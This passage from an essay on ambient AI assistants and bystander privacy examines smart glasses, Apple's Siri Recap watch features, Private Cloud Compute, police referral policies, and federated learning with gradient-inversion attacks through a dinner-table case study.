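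European privacy regulators hold the developer responsible even for the most innocent of these purposes. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on October 13, 2026, a company that analyzes a picture with other people in it to answer a wearer's question can be a "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. The company should not rely on wearers to meet its own obligations, such as telling bystanders what is happening. The Board adds that any new processing must be compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected.

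That last rule resembles contextual integrity, but the law compares a new use with the purpose for which the company collected the data, whereas Nissenbaum compares it with the setting in which Ana spoke. If a company announces from the start that it collects speech to train models, it has no change of purpose to explain, though it still needs a legal basis for the training. But the announcement doesn't change Ana's expectations at dinner.

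### Using the words without getting a copy

Some of these purposes don't require the developer to see the transcript. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Trask and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means someone can use data without receiving a copy. Output privacy concerns whether anyone can recover the data from the results.

A developer can protect input privacy without protecting output privacy, or the reverse. Suppose it wants to know how often its watches mishear names. If each watch sends an encrypted count and the developer can decrypt only the total, it learns something from the dinner without getting a copy of the conversation. But if the total covers a single household, it reveals what happened there, so there is no output privacy. A developer whose staff read every transcript but publish only one national average protects the output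 but not the input.

Training a model on what an assistant witnesses can expose that information in two ways. Staff may read the examples, and the finished model may later repeat a sentence from them to a stranger. Special hardware and training without central collection can reduce these risks, but both have limits. Human review is harder to make private, because the reviewer has to read or hear the material. The most a developer can do is remove details first or use conversations whose speakers have agreed to the review.

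Neither kind of privacy guarantees that a use is appropriate. Maya's watch could infer Ana's pregnancy, pick an advertisement for prams and show it to Maya without sending the developer any data. Nobody outside the family would have learned anything, but the developer would still have used what Ana confided to her sister to sell something.

### Two cases of recordings that went further

A 2023 US lawsuit gives the fullest official account of a developer's use of household speech. The Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator, over recordings by its Alexa assistant. Alexa saves each request as an audio file and a text transcript. Amazon had promised users that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to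 develop products.

The government also alleged that Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to users' recordings for at least a year, many of whom had no business need for the files. The Justice Department says the company kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. Amazon settled for $25 million, so no court tested the allegations. Under the settlement, it may not use voice information to create or improve a product after a customer has told it to delete that information.

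The transcripts matter more here than the audio because Ana's secret is in her words, not her voice. The case also shows how hard it can be to delete data that has spread through a large company, so a developer that wants to promise deletion has to know where all the copies are. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was failing to delete users' location data properly, and did not get the problem fully under control until early 2022.

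The second case concerns camera glasses. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published an investigation based partly on interviews with workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labeled data for Meta. According to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), the workers described reviewing footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses that showed people undressing, using bathrooms and having intimate moments. Fortune (2026) reports that workers also saw credit card numbers, and that one pair of glasses left on a bedside table captured the wearer's partner, who had never consented.

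Some of this footage may have reached reviewers by accident. When a wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks a question, the assistant may take a picture to answer it. According to UploadVR, an update meant to make such questions more natural also made the glasses far more likely to take an unintended picture when they wrongly detect the phrase, in which case even the wearer hasn't decided to share anything. In October 2026, a user sued Meta, alleging that his glasses had also recorded audio of several conversations although he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

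Meta does not dispute that people review what its glasses send, and told Fortune that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as its privacy policy states. In a lawsuit filed in California in March, the plaintiffs accuse Meta of misleading buyers with the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you". On August 31, they widened the suit to cover bystanders. They argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to storage and inspection by workers overseas. Meta told Hong that it will fight the allegations, that many other companies do the same, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. The allegations remain unproven.

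The bystanders' argument seems right as a matter of norms, whatever the court decides about the law. Someone who smiles for a friend's camera has agreed to let the friend have the picture, but not to let a labeler in Nairobi look at it for a different purpose.

Outsiders learned about this flow from the reviewers, who lost their work when Meta later ended its contract with Sama. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that 1,108 workers received six days' notice, and that British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations. Two US senators started their own inquiry in the autumn, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

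### What current terms allow

Developers' terms vary considerably in how precisely they describe retention, training and review. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 11, 2026, is fairly specific. By default, Apple does not store audio of Siri requests. It does store transcripts, which it may keep for up to two years and use to fine-tune its models. It may also review a small subset of transcripts and keep that subset longer. Apple says it never sells this data or builds marketing profiles from it.

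Users can also choose to let Apple store audio samples. According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, only Apple employees review the recordings, while graders may see other samples. So reviewers hear a user's voice only if the user has agreed to it, but they may read the user's words without that agreement.

Apple attaches the transcripts to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, instead of to the user's account. This protects Maya, the user, better than her sister Ana. If Maya asks Siri to remind her that Ana hasn't told her employer, a hospital, about the baby, the request contains much of what someone would need to identify Ana. Apple's terms also predate Siri Recap, the feature that takes notes through the day, and they describe interactions with Siri rather than conversations between people.

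Meta's position is less clear. EPIC (2026) objected in a letter that Meta had changed its terms in 2025 to store audio from the glasses in the cloud and train AI on it, with no way for customers to opt out. But The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes a privacy policy under which Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with active consent. The two may be describing terms for different regions, but either way, any choice would belong to the wearer.

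Several companies' terms on human review are similar and rather vague. Cheon, Joo and colleagues collected the relevant passages in October 2026 for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026). Under Meta's AI terms of May 13, 2026, review of interactions "may be automated or manual (human)". Google discloses on its Gemini privacy page, dated September 24, that human reviewers may read chats. xAI's terms, dated September 11, allow its personnel to review content. Cheon, Joo and colleagues also cite an earlier study by King and others, which found that AI companies' privacy policies often leave out key information about training and retention.

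### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to want to train on real conversations. An assistant trained on actors reading scripts in a quiet room will do badly in a kitchen with the tap running. Speech also varies from person to person. The FTC, while criticizing Amazon, observed that children's speech differs markedly from adults', which made the Alexa recordings valuable for training. If only confident, well-off adults volunteer their recordings, the assistant may serve everyone else worse. The EDPB accepts that smart glasses can help people with disabilities, for example by describing hazards aloud, and people who rely on those descriptions need them to be accurate.

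Safety is another reason for a developer to look at how people use its assistant. A developer that never looks may not notice that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice, or that a stalker is using it to follow someone. Human reviewers can catch some of the problems that automated checks miss.

These are good arguments for having some data, but they don't show that the data must come from people who never agreed to provide it. A developer can pay groups of friends to wear its devices at dinner, with everyone at the table agreeing beforehand. It can also deliberately recruit children (through their parents), older people and speakers with unusual accents. Collecting data this way costs more and will miss some rare failures. When a user reports a fault, the developer can ask for that one example, and also ask any other speakers whose words are in it.

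Applying contextual integrity also means considering who gains and who bears the risk. Maya gets a better assistant and the developer gets a better product, while Ana risks being recognized. Filtering lowers that risk, but the plaintiffs in the lawsuit against Meta allege that some workers saw identifiable faces despite it. Safety monitoring is a stronger reason to send data to the developer than product improvement is, because it may protect people like Ana. But it justifies looking at what Maya asks the assistant to do much more readily than reading what Ana tells Maya.

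European regulators have come close to this conclusion about training. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the European Data Protection Board considers consent from non-users difficult to obtain. The main alternative is "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. The board thinks developers would find this "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. Its statement does not bind any particular company.

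The law may soon become more permissive. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes proposals, backed by the EU's member states, that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. The member states' version drops the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed, so a company could in some circumstances continue despite an objection. A campaigner told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove" that a company trained on one's data. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands, and expect a ruling by December 24, 2026.

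### When the developer calls the police

Police and courts can demand the data a developer has kept. Most people accept this when there is a valid warrant, and it gives developers a good reason to keep little, since they can't hand over transcripts they have deleted. It is harder to decide when a developer should go to the police on its own initiative, which Cheon and colleagues call "proactive referral".

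Two recent cases show the risks a developer faces in deciding whether to report a user to the police. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Anthropic's assistant Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan.

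Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, staff review, the referral itself, and later use by prosecutors and courts. Each stage changes the recipient, the information or the reason for passing it on, so each needs its own justification. For example, the chance that a referral will prevent a killing doesn't automatically justify punishing someone for what she typed.

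They derive eight criteria from American rules on therapists, medical records and private communications, and from some proposals of their own. Some criteria are required, some are recommended, and the rest are "presumptive", meaning that a company may depart from them only under narrow exceptions published in advance.

They then compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with the criteria that apply to companies. Only OpenAI limited referral to imminent risks of harm to others, in an April 2026 notice, and stated that trained people review a case first. But its September privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments to protect its rights or property, and OpenAI does not explain which document takes precedence. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to people or property. No company required an identifiable target, listed the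 facts it uses to decide on a referral or promised to tell users afterward.

The three evaluators, all among the study's authors, agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. They judged published policies, so a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. The favorable findings about OpenAI also depend on reading its specific notice as overriding its general policy.

The study covers what users write to an AI. To see how its criteria would apply to overheard speech, suppose Ana complains about her boss at dinner and says, "I'm going to kill him."

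| Criterion | Strength | Ana's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Met, if one takes her literally |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Not met: she mentions no time or preparation |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | Met: her boss |
| A decision based on facts, by a human, with the deciding factors published | Required | A reviewer has to read more of the dinner to understand one sentence |
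| A recipient suited to the risk | Recommended | The police, if the threat is real |
| No more information than necessary | Required | The surrounding talk includes her pregnancy |
| Separate control over use for punishment | Recommended, for the state | A joke between sisters could become evidence |
| Notice beforehand, and preferably afterward | Notice beforehand is required | Ana never saw the policy, and the developer may know her only as a voice |

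Ana's remark should stay at the table. But the last row is a problem even in serious cases. Bystanders never get advance notice, so requiring it would wrongly prevent a developer from ever justifying a referral of what a bystander says, even a detailed plan to shoot somebody tonight. A dinner guest who heard such a plan would be expected to call for help, and most people know this without reading a policy. When there is an immediate danger to life, that shared expectation can reasonably replace notice.

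But unlike a guest who happens to hear one conversation, a developer would have to scan all of them. Suppose that ten million watches each hear 100 conversations a week, and that 1,000 of those billion conversations contain a real plan to hurt someone. A detector that caught every plan and wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 10,000 would still produce about 100,000 false flags each week, or roughly 99 of every 100 flags. If people reviewed the flags to protect users from the software's mistakes, strangers would read about 100,000 innocent private conversations a week.

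A developer that doesn't otherwise receive household speech shouldn't start collecting it to look for threats. If it already processes the speech for another reason, it could refer only cases of immediate danger to an identifiable person, without the exceptions that Cheon and colleagues allow for typed conversations. Meta already has a separate clause for people who interact with its products without an account. Its example in that clause is a genuine risk of death or imminent bodily harm, which is narrower than the list it applies to account holders. But this is only an example, and a passerby may not count as interacting with a Meta product.

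Worries that fall short of an emergency allow a gentler option. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that can notify a contact chosen by the user when a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. A trained person reviews each notification first, and the message leaves out the details of the chat. A watch could similarly ask Maya whether anything is wrong, since she heard Ana's tone of voice and knows what the boss is like. This would be a bad idea if Maya were the one making threats.

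## Does keeping the processing on the device honor the norms?

On-device processing runs the models on the user's own hardware, so the raw data need not leave it. This is appealing because a developer cannot train on, review or hand over data it never receives. When the device isn't powerful enough, the developer can instead use protected cloud processing, which runs the models on servers built so that the operator cannot read or keep the data. Outsiders can check proofs of these protections. Apple's watch uses both methods, so it is a good test of how much they help someone like Ana.

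### Isolated chips and servers that keep nothing

Ordinarily, a phone's operating system can read whatever is in the phone's memory, and so can malware that takes control of the operating system. Isolated hardware is a compartment of the chip that the operating system cannot read. A program inside the compartment processes the data, and only the result leaves. Two devices with such compartments can also encrypt data sent from one compartment to the other, so that neither operating system can read it in transit.

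The cloud is harder. A messaging service can encrypt messages from end to end because its servers only pass them along, but a server that has to summarize a conversation needs to read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of the system Apple introduced in 2024, accepts this. Software on the server reads the request, and the rest of the design tries to ensure that no person can. A request goes through roughly these steps:

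1. The server's hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that nobody can copy out of the chip. This is known as attestation.
2. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
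4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login and no general-purpose log, so Apple's engineers cannot look inside even during a breakdown.

A fingerprint in a log is useful only if somebody examines the software it identifies. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, so phones may send requests to a version for weeks before any outsider has examined it. But nobody can remove a log entry without detection, so if Apple ever approved software that secretly copied requests, it would leave lasting evidence.

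Under its terms of September 14, 2026, Apple may still collect the approximate size of a request, the feature that made it and the time it took, but not its content or the user's identity. Users can export a report of the requests their devices have sent, including those from a watch. Maya could therefore check what her watch sent after dinner, but Ana could not.

### From Ana's voice to Maya's note

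Suppose Maya's watch is an Apple Watch Series 12 with Siri Recap switched on. According to the Apple privacy paper quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, a small model on the watch first detects that people nearby are talking, without transcribing them. Audio enters a buffer in the Secure Exclave, an isolated compartment of the chip, only after the model detects talking.

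The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the matching compartment in Maya's iPhone. The encryption keys belong to those two devices and change over time, as Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) explains. Software in the phone's compartment turns the speech into text and condenses it to less than half its length. Apple says this step removes filler words, repetition and signs of tone but preserves the topics. Both devices then delete the audio.

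The phone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute along with some context. That context consists of what is playing, calendar entries, and rough place labels such as "home" or "grocery store", according to *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026) by Fortuna, who extracts evidence from Apple devices for a living. The server writes a summary and sends it back encrypted. The summary appears in the Siri app on Maya's phone and syncs to her other devices under keys that Apple does not hold.

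Live Rewind, the watch's other listening feature, usually works without the cloud. When Maya double-presses a button, the watch shows the last 15 seconds of speech word for word. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless she saves it or asks Siri about it, in which case it also goes to Private Cloud Compute.

Apple promises to make no audio recordings. It also says it keeps nothing on its servers and that Recap summaries can be deleted automatically within seven days unless the wearer saves them. Apple says it doesn't train its models on data from these features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026).

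The main promise to people nearby is that neither feature identifies who is speaking, but a summary can still contain a name that somebody said aloud. Recap also tries to leave out hateful speech, encouragement of self-harm, financial data, passwords and government identity numbers, though Apple warns that the filter may miss some sensitive information. The listed examples don't include health, so a summary could probably mention Ana's pregnancy and that her boss doesn't know yet.

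Apple says that Recap favors the conversation most audible to the wearer and uses the length and clarity of speech to prioritize the wearer's own conversations over those of passersby. Recap pauses while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones.

### Other people's conversations

Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, wore an Apple Watch Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 with Recap set to listen all day. Cox (2026) reports in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* that the watch summarized his chat with a barista who didn't know it was listening. The summary included how the barista had bought a video game cheaply.

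Cox then sat down in a corner to type, and the watch summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details. At home, the watch picked up a therapy session that his partner was having, as well as fragments of his partner's phone conversation in a different room.

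Bot Mutiny reports that his partner said the therapy summary did not accurately reflect the session. That hardly makes it better, because the summary still gave specifics of what the two people had discussed, and it would also have given anyone who read it a false idea of someone's therapy.

When Cox asked about the conversations he had not joined, Apple repeated its statement about favoring the most audible conversation and gave the example of a lecture in a quiet room. This suggests that the café summaries resulted at least partly from the design, not just from a bug. Cox was typing in silence, so the barista may well have been the most audible speaker, as a lecturer would be. A rule that puts the wearer's conversations first also has no effect when the wearer isn't talking to anyone.

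Cox's test covered one person's weekend with unfinished software, and he chose the most intrusive setting. Wearers can restrict Recap to certain hours or places. If he had chosen working hours, the watch might have missed the weekend, but it would still have been listening in the café on a Monday afternoon.

A second reporter had similar trouble. In *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026), she describes finding a summary of a private talk with her husband that got an important health detail wrong. She had agreed to the feature, but it stays on until she turns it off, so she accidentally captured private conversations that she didn't want summarized. Even the user's consent is therefore weaker than it looks, because agreeing to the setting didn't mean she agreed to the capture of each conversation.

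### Data that leaves by other routes

Apple's guarantees cover a particular route from the watch to the summary, and other parts of the same assistant may use different routes. Security researcher Yoav Magid inspected the network traffic of Apple's AI features for a 2025 Black Hat conference talk. In *AppleStorm*, he showed that asking Siri about the weather also sent Apple the user's location, information about installed and active apps, and details of what was playing. Asking Siri to send a message sent Apple data about the message, even though Magid classed the task as running on the device.

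This data went to ordinary Apple servers, not to Private Cloud Compute. Magid found that the features still worked when he blocked one of the destinations, which suggests that they didn't need to send that data. He also pointed out that Siri and Apple Intelligence had separate terms and privacy policies, although users encountered both in the same app.

The talk came a year before the watch features and doesn't show that Recap's text leaves the device by these routes. It does show how easily a user could misjudge what a promise covers. Apple says it keeps nothing if Maya lets Recap take notes at dinner. But if she later dictates a reminder about Ana's pregnancy to Siri, the ordinary Siri terms may apply, and those let Apple keep a transcript. Apple also says that if a user lets other apps use its speech recognition, the audio may go to Apple, and few people at a dinner table could say which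 of these terms applied to what they said.

### How strong is the isolation?

Isolated hardware on servers has known limits too. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the recordings to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from isolated hardware made by Intel and AMD. The stolen keys can also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

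Attestation keys are the worst ones to lose because an attacker could use them to make a machine running any software pass the phone's check. The researchers built their device for under $1,000 from secondhand equipment, but an attacker needs physical access to the server. Intel (2025) replied that its technology's protections still do not cover such physical attacks.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips, which this attack did not target. But in June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the system's work would move to Google's data centers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) confirm in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the Google servers rely on Intel and Nvidia technology for isolation. Apple says that Recap uses Private Cloud Compute but does not say whose servers handle it.

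Apple seems to have planned for this kind of attack. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, so a stranger's server with a stolen key should not qualify. For components that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key should not be enough. Even an attacker who tampered with a server would find it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to it. When Apple announced the expansion, it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

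All this is a fairly remote danger for Ana. Somebody who wants to know about her pregnancy could look at the summary on Maya's phone instead of breaking into a data center. Privacy Guides similarly warns that a week of summaries could reveal a lot to anyone who used malware to get into the phone.

### Google's version

Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. One of its first uses was summarizing transcripts in the Recorder app on Pixel 10 phones, according to Particle News' *Google launches Private AI Compute to bring Gemini power to the cloud*. Recorder is a less demanding test of the norms than Recap because a person has to choose to record first.

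The two systems have a lot in common. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists isolated servers, encrypted memory, relays that hide the user's address and no remote login on the AI chips. But at least at launch, they differed in who checked the servers. An Apple device compares a server's fingerprint with the public log before sending anything. A Google phone trusts a key built into its software, and Google's own internal systems check the server before letting it use the matching key.

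Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the design strongly protects users against a rogue employee, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to expose it.

They consider that power unavoidable. Some chip has to process the data in readable form, so whoever designs the chip could build in a way to copy the data. Mathematical methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but only for simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

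The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs the phone, writes the software that checks the servers, and approves everything the servers run. Still, Apple had made it harder to hide a change of policy than Google had. In November 2025, Google was publishing fingerprints of its server software, but it had only promised to let outsiders inspect the phone's checks and more of the software later. It is reasonable to trust Apple's system more because outsiders can inspect more of it, but users of either system still have to trust the company that makes it.

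The review also found that an attacker might be able to identify who sent a request by studying the timing of traffic through the relay. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult, and the reviewers rated the weakness as hard to exploit. They did not examine the AMD isolation that Google's intermediate servers depend on. Moghimi's *SNPeek* presents a tool for studying leaks from that AMD technology. The tool records patterns in how a protected program uses memory, which can reveal something about the data even when it stays encrypted. Moghimi tried it on real privacy software whose programmers had not guarded against such leaks.

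### Scoring the dinner

The table scores Recap's design on the five parameters of an information flow, assuming that it works as Apple describes.

| Parameter | What the design limits | What it leaves open | Score for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Recap favors long, clear speech near the wearer | Anyone audible can become a source, including people talking to someone else | Weak |
| Recipient | Apple's staff cannot read the text | Maya gets a written note, and so does anyone she sends it to | Strong against Apple, absent otherwise |
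| Subject | The note has no speaker labels | Names that people say aloud may stay, and Maya knows who was at dinner | Weak |
| Information type | No audio, fewer than half the words, and usually no bank details or passwords | The pregnancy and Ana's silence at work | Partial |
| Transmission principle | Servers delete the text at once, and notes can expire within a week | Maya can save any note, and nobody asks Ana | Partial |

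The change in the recipient row is an achievement. Of the four flows from the dinner, the transcript to the developer looked the hardest to justify, because Ana had confided in her sister, not a company. A server that processes her words briefly, shares them with no one and keeps no copy is much closer to Maya's notebook than to a listener at the table. Fortuna adds that there should be no audio file for anyone to seize or subpoena, which is a clear improvement on a speaker that uploads recordings.

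But unlike a notebook, the watch starts recording by itself. The capture happens before any of the protections apply, and they don't make it more acceptable to the barista's customers. *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) argues that a transcript is a type of recording even if the device soon discards it, and that Apple now has to explain how it protects people who are not its customers. Recap produces a note about the private lives of the barista's customers, which weakens Apple's possible reply that momentary processing harms nobody. That reply would be decent if the processing left no record, as when the watch listens for a smoke alarm.

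The note can also outlast Maya's own memory of the evening, because she can save it indefinitely. Deleting notes after a week is a sensible default because it roughly imitates forgetting, but Maya alone decides whether to override it.

The last two flows, to the insurer and to the brother's assistant, are almost unaffected. Recap doesn't fill in forms or negotiate with other assistants. But Apple lets users export summaries to other apps, and an app that fills in forms could use Ana's news under its own terms. Even if there is no audio to pass on, Maya can share a summary, and a court might be able to order her to produce one.

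Exporting a summary can be appropriate. The reporter in IT Brief New Zealand's story showed a meeting recap to a colleague who had missed the meeting, which most people at work would welcome. But the watch handles a staff meeting and something a sister says in confidence the same way. Apple could at least make summaries of personal conversations harder to export than summaries of meetings. Maya could still retype the news or repeat it aloud, but she would have to think about it first.

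### The cost of knowing less

MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks of use that Apple's privacy safeguards limit Recap's value. MacDailyNews' *Apple Watch’s Siri Recap and Live Rewind AI features* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg review found little practical value in either listening feature. Recap did help the reporter in IT Brief New Zealand's story by preserving a detail she wanted for an article and reminding her to text a friend about a musician. But one bullet point in a note about Thanksgiving week read only "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". She found Recap less intrusive but also less useful than two rival recorders, Amazon's Bee and the Plaud NotePin S.

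Some of the errors probably come from not tracking who is speaking. A friend told the reporter about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, and Recap mistook the reporter for the producer. It also presented dialogue from television and video games the same way as real conversations.

The same mistake could cause harm after the dinner. A note that reads "Pregnancy discussed; employer not yet informed" protects Ana a little if a stranger finds it, because it doesn't name her. But an assistant that later used the note to fill in Maya's insurance form might conclude that Maya is pregnant and give the insurer a false answer. If Maya corrected it, she might have to explain whose pregnancy it was.

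To judge whether a flow of information honors the norms, an assistant must know who spoke, whom the information is about and on what condition the speaker shared it. Recap doesn't identify speakers, and the condensing step removes signs of tone. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told the reporter that much of a conversation's meaning lies in tone and in words that Apple deems non-essential. A program that condenses text by topic might drop "Keep this between us" because it adds nothing to the topic, even though the assistant needs that sentence to decide what it may repeat.

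So a developer has to choose between an assistant that knows too little to recognize a confidence and one that knows enough but holds more that could leak. Isolated hardware eases this tradeoff. Software inside the phone's protected compartment could use the full transcript to work out that a remark was about someone else's health and that the speaker wanted it kept private. It could then delete the transcript and protect Ana by attaching a label to the note that doesn't name her, such as "told in confidence, do not export".

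Recognizing voices would help too. If the watch could recognize Maya's voice, it could discard any conversation in which she didn't speak. That would have protected the café customers, and probably the therapy session, but it would also discard the lectures that Apple wants Recap to summarize. Maya can agree to let the watch store a pattern of her voice. But to recognize Ana, the watch would need a pattern of her voice too, and Ana could fairly object to that more than to the note.

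Software will also misread some confidences, because sisters don't always say when something is private. Before saving or exporting a note that seems to concern another person's health, money or work, the watch could ask Maya whether that person would mind. She may not know for certain, but she knows Ana and was there for the conversation.

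## Do federated learning and differential privacy honor the norms?

Apple says it doesn't train its models on what Siri Recap hears. A developer that wanted to train on dinner conversations could promise to do so without collecting them, using federated learning and differential privacy. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on many devices, without collecting the raw data in one place. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Federated learning mostly protects what goes into training (input privacy) and differential privacy protects what comes out (output privacy), so developers often combine them.

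### Training without collecting

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, *w*.
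2. Each device splits its own examples into small batches. For each batch *b*, it changes the weights slightly to reduce the model's error *ℓ*: *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*ℓ*(*w*; *b*). Here ∇*ℓ*, the gradient, is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step.
3. After one or more passes through its examples, device *k* sends its changed weights, *w*ₖ, to the server.
4. The server averages the results, counting devices with more examples more heavily: new *w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ. Device *k* has *n*ₖ examples, and *n* is the total across the chosen devices.

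If Maya's watch holds 200 of the 10,000 examples in a round, its weights make up 2% of the average. The server can then discard the individual updates. McMahan and colleagues present this as a form of data minimization, though they acknowledge that users must still place some trust in the server.

Federated learning suits a keyboard better than a family dinner. Devices usually train only while they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so Maya's watch or phone would have to keep the audio of Ana until that night, whereas Recap deletes audio as soon as it has the text. A speech model also needs a correct transcript to learn from. A keyboard model can learn from the typing itself, because the next word someone types is the word the model should have predicted, but nobody at dinner writes down what they said. Unless Maya corrects her notes, the developer would have to rely on another model's transcript,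 which might be wrong, or ask a person to listen, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Hiding each update in a sum

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each device's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Suppose that three watches each have an update consisting of a single number:

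| Watch | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | 5 | +30 (shared with Leo), +12 (shared with Priya) | 47 |
| Leo's | 2 | −30 (shared with Maya), +7 (shared with Priya) | −21 |
| Priya's | 4 | −12 (shared with Maya), −7 (shared with Leo) | −15 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The server can compute that the updates add up to 11, but not that Maya's was 5. A real update has millions of numbers, and the masks are large enough to make each masked number look random.

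If Priya's watch loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the remedy, in which devices hold pieces of each other's secrets and the remaining ones help the server remove the missing device's masks. The original version also scales poorly because it needs a mask for every pair of devices, or about 21 million masks in a round with 6,500 devices. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version reduces that number by having each device share masks with only some of the others.

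Secure aggregation hides Maya's update only if the other participants are real. A developer that ran fake devices in place of Leo's and Priya's could subtract the fake updates from the sum and see hers.

### What an update gives away

McMahan and colleagues noted from the start that an update can reveal the examples behind it because it depends on them. In a simple model with one weight per word, an update can change only the weights of the words someone typed, so the server could see exactly which words those were. In a modern network, each word affects many more weights, but someone with both the model and an update can search for text that would have produced that update.

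In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recovered texts from updates to a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Each text was 16 tokens (words or parts of words), long enough for "Ana is pregnant and hasn't told them at work." They recovered nearly all of the text when an update was based on only one, scoring 98.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original. The score was 92.2 when an update combined eight texts.

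They then added random noise to the updates, at levels that still let the model train well. At the highest level they tested, the scores fell to 71.1 for one text and 19.4 for eight. A leading earlier attack recovered nothing once they added any noise, so a developer that tested only against that attack would have been falsely reassured.

In these experiments the attacker saw each device's update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The texts were also short Wikipedia passages, although attacks on longer texts are improving. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier methods for long texts and large batches.

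There is less evidence on speech. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes a method that recovers acoustic features from an update and reconstructs the sound from them. For images, the danger may be smaller than early demonstrations suggested. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues found that recovering pictures was improbable with modern models in realistic configurations, even when an update came from a single picture. They leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data.

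They also warn that too much fear has drawbacks. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights they exchanged might expose patients' data, and the project was not extended. The regulator now views such methods more favorably, provided that organizations assess the specific risks.

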